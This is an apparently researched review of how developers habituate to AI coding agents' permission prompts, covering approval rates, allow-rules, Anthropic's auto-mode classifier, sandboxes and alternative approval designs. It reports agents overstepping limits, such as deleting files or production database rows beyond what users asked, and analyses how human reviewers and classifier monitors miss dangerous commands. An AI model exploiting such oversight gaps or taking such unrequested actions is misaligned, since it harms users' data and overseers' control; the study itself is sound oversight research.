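The students in the app store experiment saw about 71 warnings in three weeks. A developer who approves a coding agent's actions one by one can see that many in a day, and most of the prompts contain code instead of a short list of permissions. Much of the evidence about how developers respond comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in interrupting its users less often.

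### What the prompt contains and when it appears

In a coding agent, a language model chooses each step and a program called a harness carries it out on the developer's computer. The harness returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step, and this repeats until the task is done. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session may involve hundreds of these steps. The harness can stop before any step and show a permission prompt.

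Harnesses differ in when they ask developers to approve an action. Zhong and colleagues compared the rules that six harnesses apply to their own tools for reading and writing files.

| Harness | Files inside the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (manual approval) | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
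| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses |

These rules do not cover the shell, the text interface through which an agent can run almost any program. Harnesses compare the text of each shell command with a list of patterns to determine whether to allow it, refuse it or prompt the developer. Some also run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. If a command fails there, work stalls and the developer may get another prompt, this time to approve running the command without the sandbox.

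Shell prompts can be hard to read. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt contained a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for the old and new words. One option was to approve the script and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option to save time would probably also be approving later edits to other files.

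Even a short command can be hard to judge, because the approval prompt does not show all the code that the command will run. The command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever setup.py contains. Similarly, "cargo build" is an everyday command for compiling a program, but if the project includes a malicious component, the same command can read the developer's private login key. A developer with no habituation to prompts can therefore read and understand the command and still approve something harmful.

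Zhong and colleagues write that users who leave the prompts on see hundreds per session. Anthropic estimates dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and has found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At 100 prompts a day, a developer who took 20 seconds to work out each command would spend 33 minutes a day on them. Clicking after two seconds would take about three minutes. Some developers may have decided that the extra half hour is not worth it, as Herley argues users do with security advice.

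### Approval rates and allow-rules

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. An approval rate alone does not show how carefully people read the prompts.

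The fall in refusals between the two dates, from 7% to 3%, is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agents' requests may have improved. The mix of users may also have changed, since some had switched to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic does not explain how it counted either figure, so part of the difference could come from the counting.

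Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and Anthropic concludes from this that people look harder at plans. The difference does show that users still respond to some of what the agent puts in front of them. But a plan contains many choices, and a developer may reject it because they want a different approach, without having noticed any danger. Plans are also rarer than permission requests, use ordinary language and appear before the work begins, and any of these differences could encourage people to read them.

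Many users avoid some prompts by writing allow-rules, which let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, such as one permitting any command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so in practice such a rule permits nearly everything.

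The 5% and 43% may be shares of all active users, in which case almost half had given the agent nearly free use of the shell, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about a quarter of active users had. Either way, the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some time, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

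The 97% acceptance rate therefore covers only the commands that still required approval. People tend to exempt the commands they approve most often, so unusual requests should make up a larger share of the remaining prompts. Users still accepted nearly all of them. However, a broad rule that exempts Python commands also exempts the riskiest ones, so the remaining prompts may not have been more dangerous on average.

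Experienced users turn the prompts off more often than beginners do. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives its main result. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust. It also notes that Claude Code asks about each action by default, so part of the rise may come from people setting it up the way they prefer (reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

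The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. This suggests that many of them had changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it. But users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve each action can refuse a request, so the higher rate does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

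Habituation may lead developers to turn on automatic approval. A developer who has clicked "Yes" two hundred times without reading might reasonably conclude that the clicks add nothing and turn the prompts off. Habituation cannot directly explain the approvals that follow, because a person cannot habituate to a prompt that never appears.

### What developers say about their own habits

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns they had found. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

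Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. These shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so a few people must have chosen more than one answer. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this last figure is probably an underestimate because it relies on self-reports.

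In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 of the 107 respondents claimed close attention without claiming to read requests carefully. They may have meant that they look for particular things: 31.8% said they check which file the request names, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on recognizing those requests at a glance, and a developer might miss a deletion in the third line of a long script.

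The interviews suggest that developers became less careful for several reasons. One participant had worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." This could be habituation, or a conclusion that the requests were safe. Another complained that checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This is closer to the reasoned decision that Herley describes. A third described reading nothing at all when they had three hours to deliver some work. Others reasonably paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox where it could do little damage.

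Respondents also named things they would never allow: access to sensitive data (61.7%), full administrator rights (56.1%), and deletion (23.4%). One interviewee recalled questioning an agent's request to delete the entire C drive. Such an extreme request is easy to remember and probably easy to spot. The survey cannot show how often people approved less obvious dangerous requests, because they would not know they had missed them.

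Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, and people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part. The researchers also had no records of what anyone had clicked. The answers are better evidence for the variety of reasons than for how common each one is.

### Reports of lost and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had occurred, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labeled the first 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

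They judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the request. Six reports involved both. Faults in the model and in the harness contributed more often, to 168 and 218 reports respectively.

Zhong and colleagues use the category containing these 80 reports for people who had enabled "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without prompting, so most of these users probably saw no prompt they could have approved carelessly. The researchers attribute the choice of this mode to fatigue from hundreds of prompts, but a bug report about a deleted folder rarely includes the user's reason for changing a setting. They have no separate category for users who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading it. Such cases may be rare,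 or people may be reluctant to describe them in public.

The reports also do not show that turning off prompts makes accidents more likely. Users had automatic approval on in 28% of the reports, only slightly more than the quarter of Claude Code sessions in June 2026 that began with permission checks off. The two shares are not really comparable, because the reports cover 13 harnesses and an earlier period, and many do not mention the user's settings. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions with and without prompts ended without harm.

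Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the files were recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of them. Undo, Raskin's preferred remedy, would have helped many of the affected users, but not those whose passwords or keys had leaked.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic measured a catch rate in a test and published it in its August 2026 post announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and small-team plans.

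Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

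The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

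| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The bottom row shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. At their overall catch rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently also hard for people, which weakens the hope that a human will catch what the software misses.

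Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early in a session to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

### Who the testers were and what they had to lose

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it chose the commands, the testers and the results to publish. That doesn't make the numbers false, and the gap between 800 and 6 is far too large to be an accident. But readers have to take a good deal on trust, because Anthropic seems not to have published the list of commands, the testers' experience or the number of people in the early and late groups. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its post but developers in the caption of its chart, as quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). The difference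 matters because someone who rarely uses a shell may not recognize a dangerous command even after reading it twice.

The testers also had nothing to lose if an agent deleted the files in a test environment, so a tester who read and understood the command might still have approved it. Schechter and colleagues found the same problem with bank customers, who took more risks when playing a role than when using their own accounts. Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody has measured how many more.

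Each tester encountered one dangerous command. This is realistic in one way, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, and people search less carefully for things they seldom find. But it also means no tester had a chance to learn from a mistake. A developer who has lost a day's work by approving a command may read later ones more carefully.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is hard to know whether they refused dangerous ones because they recognized the danger. Claude Code's actual users refuse about 3% of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command than a harmless one.

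### How much of the result is habituation

The decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but it explains few of the missed commands. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught 179 commands instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

This calculation could underestimate the effect of habituation, because habituation is usually steepest at the start, and "early in a session" is not the same as the first prompt. But even if testers would have caught 30% at the first prompt, the decline from there would account for about 173 misses, less than a fifth of the total, so most of the testers who missed the command would have missed it without habituation.

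Some participants may already have been habituated. Those who had used coding agents at work had perhaps seen thousands of similar prompts, and a night's rest would have restored only part of their attention. Others may have read the command without understanding it, or decided that a test environment needed no protection. Anthropic could easily have separated these explanations by showing the same commands to another group, one at a time and with no task to finish, and asking which were dangerous. If that group had recognized nearly all of them, most of the misses would have come from not reading the prompts. If it had recognized only a third, closer attention could have done little to help participants catch the others.

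The decline may also have causes other than habituation. Testers who click quickly see more prompts in the same time, so the group that reached 50 may have included a larger share of people who were careless from the start. If careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 5%, and neither kind changes during the session, an early group that is 60% careful would catch 17% and a late group of only hasty testers would catch 5%. This reproduces Anthropic's result without habituation, but it requires a late group with no careful testers, so I suspect that selection explains only part of the decline. Selection would matter much less if the vendor assigned the dangerous command's position at random, but Anthropic does not state how the position was chosen.

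The size of the decline can be compared with the one Vance and colleagues measured in their app store, where the log-odds of refusing a risky app fell by 0.027 with each static warning. In Anthropic's test, the odds of refusing were about 0.205 at 17% and 0.053 at 5%, so the log-odds fell by

ln(0.205) − ln(0.053) ≈ 1.36.

Anthropic does not state how many prompts apart the two groups were on average. If they were 50 apart, the decline per prompt was 1.36 / 50, or 0.027, the same as in the app store. If they were 30 apart, it was 0.045, and if 90, 0.015. The exact match is therefore probably a coincidence, but all of these values are of the same order of magnitude.

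A similar rate of decline would be of some interest because the two studies otherwise had little in common. The students saw their warnings over three weeks, while the testers saw theirs in one session. The students began by refusing 87% of the risky apps, about 70 percentage points above the testers' initial refusal rate. That gap is far larger than any change during the sessions. The students had passed a quiz on a short list of forbidden permissions, which the store described in plain words. The testers had no such list and had to recognize the danger in a command.

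### Evidence from real sessions and from plainer prompts

Anthropic also studied real work, where users have something to lose, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live service's database.

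This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the test, but Anthropic did not assign users to one mode or the other. Some people may save manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends, in which case their sessions would contain more serious harm even if they reviewed requests well. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more minor problems in one mode than the other, the percentages would differ even if the rates of serious harm across all sessions were equal.

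Anthropic's August post still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems, which seems at odds with its own test. The two are consistent if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed theirs. The test measured people clicking through a paid task, so it cannot show how well a careful reviewer does. In March, Anthropic had already written that auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action.

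Outside comment on the test has been limited. Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that constant approval does not make people safer, but notes that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Nobody seems to have repeated the test that used 1,053 testers.

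An independent experiment from the same month shows that people can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 participants had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given the assistant, and the other seven went beyond those tasks. Participants distinguished between the two kinds, blocking 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowing 94.1% of the necessary ones.

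Yan's participants, like Anthropic's testers, were paid to supervise a simulation and had nothing to lose personally. A lack of personal stake therefore doesn't by itself explain a catch rate as low as 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The session was short, and nearly four in ten actions deserved refusal, so participants had good reason to keep checking. They had also just answered questions about how they would want an assistant to handle spending, messages, deletion and private data, which probably made them more alert.

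Catch rates also varied widely between actions. Only 7 of the 34 participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Many of them may have welcomed the call even though it was unrequested, so Yan's 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% do not measure quite the same thing. But Yan's participants refused a much larger share, even though most people would object more strongly to a dangerous command than to an unrequested phone call.

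## Redesigned approvals for AI agents

Since 2025, developers and researchers have tried removing prompts or changing when they appear, what they show or what users must do to answer them. Most published results are counts of prompts or minutes, and few include catch rates. The larger user experiments each lasted one short session, so they provide little evidence about habituation.

### Sandboxes and narrow rules

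The simplest way to keep people from habituating to permission prompts is to show them fewer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. The user chooses which folders the agent may change and which internet addresses it may reach. The operating system enforces both limits, even on programs that a command starts. The user gets a prompt only when a command tries to go beyond these limits. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox removed 84% of permission prompts.

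At that rate, a developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16. A larger share of those 16 probably deserves refusal, because each concerns an attempt to leave the sandbox. If two prompts in every 1,000 are harmful and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the harmful share rises from 0.2% to 1.25%, which should help against the crying-wolf effect as well as habituation. But the 84% measures only the reduction in prompts, and Anthropic does not report whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

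Anthropic's documentation warns that a sandbox reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk. The built-in sandbox confines shell commands but not the agent's own file tools. An agent with any internet access can still leak whatever it can read, and it can damage any project folder it can write to. Users also have to adjust the limits whenever the agent needs access to something new, and those who tire of this may make them too loose.

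*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) concludes that every commercially used remedy for approval fatigue has one of two weaknesses. It either trusts the agent with more actions, as "always allow" does, or depends on someone configuring a sandbox correctly. The paper adds that screening actions by risk, which could offer both security and few prompts, is still confined to academic research. Anthropic's auto mode, released two months before the paper, seems to be a commercial example.

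In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues present a system with a narrower kind of "always allow" that reuses an approval only for the same tool and within set bounds. A user who lets the agent read one folder would get a new prompt if it tried to read another. The researchers collected ratings from 16 participants, too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate.

### A classifier in place of the user

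In auto mode, actions that only read or search run immediately. Edits inside the project also run immediately, because the developer can inspect them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's reasons, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decision. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest allow-rules, such as one for all Python commands, and keeps the narrow ones.

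The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans toward blocking. If the answer is to block, it checks the action again more slowly. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

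The second check makes auto mode practical by reducing false alarms. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, it would reach 20 false alarms in about 235 actions. At 0.4%, the rate with the second check, that would take about 5,000. However, the second check also makes the classifier miss more of the actions it should block.

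The 17% comes from about nine of the 52 actions, so its 95% interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected all 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. A careless click could therefore let one action through and also make the classifier more likely to allow the next.

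Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that the share of these attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after it made improvements. Yan cites a separate stress test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team plans on August 14, 2026. Large organizations still had to turn it on themselves. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. With so few prompts, users have little chance to habituate. Nobody seems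 to have published how well users judge the remaining prompts.

Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand. Similarly, an engineer Vorwerck interviewed uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when a session can alter live infrastructure. If such sessions are occasional, his attention has time to recover between them.

### Rules written in advance

Another way to avoid repeated questions is to have people set general rules once. Yan compared this with approving each action separately, in an experiment with 113 participants in three groups. One group of 34 answered a prompt for each of the 18 actions. For another group of 44, a model had selected beforehand ten actions that needed the participant's approval, including all seven that went beyond the assigned tasks. The other eight ran without a prompt.

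The remaining 35 wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
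| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8), though that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

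Participants' rules settled few decisions in advance, since 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". Each person saw about seven fewer prompts than in the first group, but five of those were for necessary actions that ran automatically regardless of the rules. Of the 245 overreaching actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and 199 still came to participants as prompts. Participants refused 66 of these.

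The total share blocked is therefore

share blocked by rules + share prompted × catch rate at the prompt = 0.127 + 0.812 × 0.332 ≈ 0.396.

These participants refused 33% of the overreach they saw in prompts, but would have had to refuse about 58% to match the group asked to approve each action. A remedy for fatigue lowers protection when it blocks few harmful requests itself and people become less strict about the rest.

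It is not clear why they became less strict. Participants with the strictest views may have chosen "never", which would leave more lenient people to answer the prompts. But that cannot explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% already counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already protected themselves. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how much overreach they blocked.

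The results for the group with the model are also a reason to be cautious about sandboxes and classifiers. Seven of the ten prompts this group saw should have been refused, but its participants blocked no more overreach than the people who saw all 18 actions. Showing people a higher proportion of risky requests did not make them more careful, at least in a short session.

The experiment was a poor test of whether rules remedy fatigue, because 18 actions are too few to tire anyone. In a month of real use, people who approve every action might become much less careful, while a "never" rule would keep working. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules. In the original randomized sample, which had only 16 rule writers, the gap between them and participants who approved each action was 25.0 points, so the extra recruitment probably did not cause the result.

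Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same person, and offer a narrow rule for the user to confirm. This would reduce the number of prompts, but it conflicts with the warning from Salerno and colleagues about approvals given out of fatigue. It might be safer to offer a rule only after approvals that took the user long enough to have read the request.

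### Checkpoints and whole plans

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried to find the best times for an agent to ask for confirmation. Many agents that operate websites and other software ask only at the end of a task, when an early mistake may already have spoiled every later step, but confirming every step is tedious. The researchers used a model to choose the checkpoints that minimize the total expected time, based on the chance that each step is wrong and the time needed to check the work, find the error and redo the later steps.

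Their shopping task had eight 20-second steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right. The chance of at least one error in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41%. Catching an error at the halfway point avoids wasting 80 seconds on the last four steps. A check there saves an average of about 33 seconds (41% of 80), so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

In the experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a reduction of 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

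The study did not test whether checkpoints reduce habituation. The checkpoints gave participants more prompts than the single check did, and six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to keep looking for errors. The model also counts only time, so it would treat a deleted database as a step to redo, even though a check after an irreversible action comes too late.

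Zhou and colleagues also found that participants spent 38% less time on each confirmation with checkpoints, because they had fewer steps to consider. Faster approval is therefore not always a sign of carelessness.

Users can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts, which replaces many prompts with one. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests. But the agent may not follow the plan, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that it would. The paper recommends also reviewing finished work in batches, so that a person can judge related changes together. Batch review suits code edits better than emails or payments, which are hard to reverse.

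### Prompts that show the consequences

Fewer prompts will not help much if the remaining ones are hard to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so even a careful reader of the prompt would probably approve it.

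The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
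| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

The last design included a sentence stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the relevant events, but did not tell participants whether to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further benefit of organizing it was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration, so organizing it may not have helped.

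At 100 prompts a day, a developer would spend 55 minutes reading the last design, compared with 27 for the short description. If a sandbox first reduced the number of prompts to 16, the last design would take about nine minutes. Better prompts therefore seem most useful when combined with a remedy that reduces their number. They also depend on software that can trace where a file's contents came from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test.

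### Asking reviewers for reasons

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose making reviewers think before they approve. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the prompt could include the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The paper relies on arguments and earlier research and reports no new experiment.

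Earlier research is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes evidence that such measures reduce overreliance on AI in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three such measures failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people engaged with questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing, but a writer sees such a plan far less often than a developer sees permission prompts.

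Someone who has to give a reason a hundred times a day may soon type "looks fine" as automatically as Raskin's user typed Y. The typing attractor is a more encouraging precedent because people who had to retype the message noticed changes more often, but that design was also the slowest. Mitchell and colleagues sensibly reserve their questions for high-stakes moments, and they acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them work harder.

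They also suggest planting known errors among the agent's requests. This would measure the catch rate directly, but slowly, because a reviewer who caught 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 30% and 70%. Planted errors would also make harmful requests less rare, which might keep people reading. But employers could use the results to judge staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn about such surveillance.

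They also object to automation more broadly, because the more work a system does, the less practice people get at judging it. If a classifier handles routine requests and leaves only the hardest ones to a person, that person may be more alert but less skilled.

### Polymorphic prompts for agents

Nobody seems to have published a test of polymorphic permission prompts with an AI agent. The app store experiment gives the best reason to expect some benefit. The students saw new text in a familiar frame, as developers do in an agent's permission prompts, and changing the frame slowed the decline in adherence. Shuffling the answers, as Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón did, could also interrupt a developer's habit of pressing the same key for "yes".

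Other results suggest that the benefit would be small. Zhong and colleagues found that prompts left out the command's effects. A new design may persuade a developer to read the command, but it cannot make up for that omission. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the decline during the session accounted for few of the missed commands, so preventing it would have helped little.

If the app store results applied to a developer who sees 100 prompts a day, and there were no recovery overnight, adherence to a polymorphic design would fall from 89% to 54% before the end of the second day. At 16 prompts a day, the same decline would take two working weeks. Half of the app store designs were animated, but many developers use agents in a text window, where animation is limited.

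A proper test would vary both the prompt's appearance and whether it explained the command's effects. It would include harmless planted requests that a careful reader should refuse, and it would need to last several weeks, because any new design is likely to do well on its first day.

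## Engineers confirming agent actions during incidents

An incident begins when a service that customers rely on slows down or fails. A monitoring system alerts the on-call engineer, the team member whose turn it is to respond at any hour. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run networks and IT services, describes a typical case in which a service becomes too slow just after a routine software release. The agent looks up recent changes, searches logs and measurements for the cause, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or sending traffic elsewhere.

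If the engineer has to confirm every step, the first dozen prompts might all be requests to read something, such as an error log or the list of recent releases. Then the agent asks to restart a server, and the service recovers for two minutes. Next it asks to roll the software back to the previous version, and finally to change the configuration so that the service can open more connections to its database. Each of these last three steps could make the outage worse. For example, the previous version may be unable to read records that the new version has written, and the engineer can't learn this from a prompt that shows only a version number. By the time the rollback prompt appears, the engineer has already seen a run of similar prompts that were right to approve.

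*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) reports the views of 101 developers on infrastructure and operations. They wanted AI to take over tedious work but insisted that a person approve any change to a live system. Anthropic also advises human approval for high-stakes changes.

Nobody seems to have measured how well engineers judge an agent's requests over a series of incidents. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to August 28, 2026, and found no study devoted mainly to how people perform with such an agent over time. Claims about whether engineers stop reading the requests are therefore inferences from other settings.

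The closest field study, *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025), followed a team of eight on-call engineers for 17 weeks while an AI agent commented on 232 incident tickets. The agent searched the team's runbooks (written instructions for known faults) and typically posted its first assessment within 36 seconds. The engineers decided what to do and were not asked to confirm agent actions. The study measured how long tickets took to resolve and how the runbooks changed, but not how often the engineers caught the agent's mistakes.

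### Conditions that favor a decline

The rapid succession of similar prompts is the best-supported reason to expect a decline. In experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, repetition made people miss new text, and Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on. A long incident could produce 50 or more prompts in a few hours.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. Above that limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. During an outage, slowing down prolongs the harm to customers, and a second reviewer may be asleep.

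The engineer also has other work to do, such as answering colleagues and telling customers what is happening, so dual-task interference could lower the catch rate from the first prompt. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. An agent's prompt may interrupt less because it concerns the problem the engineer is already trying to solve, but not if the engineer is writing to customers while the agent investigates.

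### Clinicians who see repeated alerts

Doctors who order drugs through a hospital computer face a decision much like the engineer's. When a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes, for example, the system shows an alert, which the doctor can override. As with a permission prompt, a careless click lets an action through. Security analysts, who sort through alarms about possible break-ins, do work closer to the engineer's, but a careless analyst overlooks a threat instead of authorizing a change. Unlike the engineer, who did not choose the agent's command, the doctor has chosen the drug and knows the patient, so many overrides are well informed.

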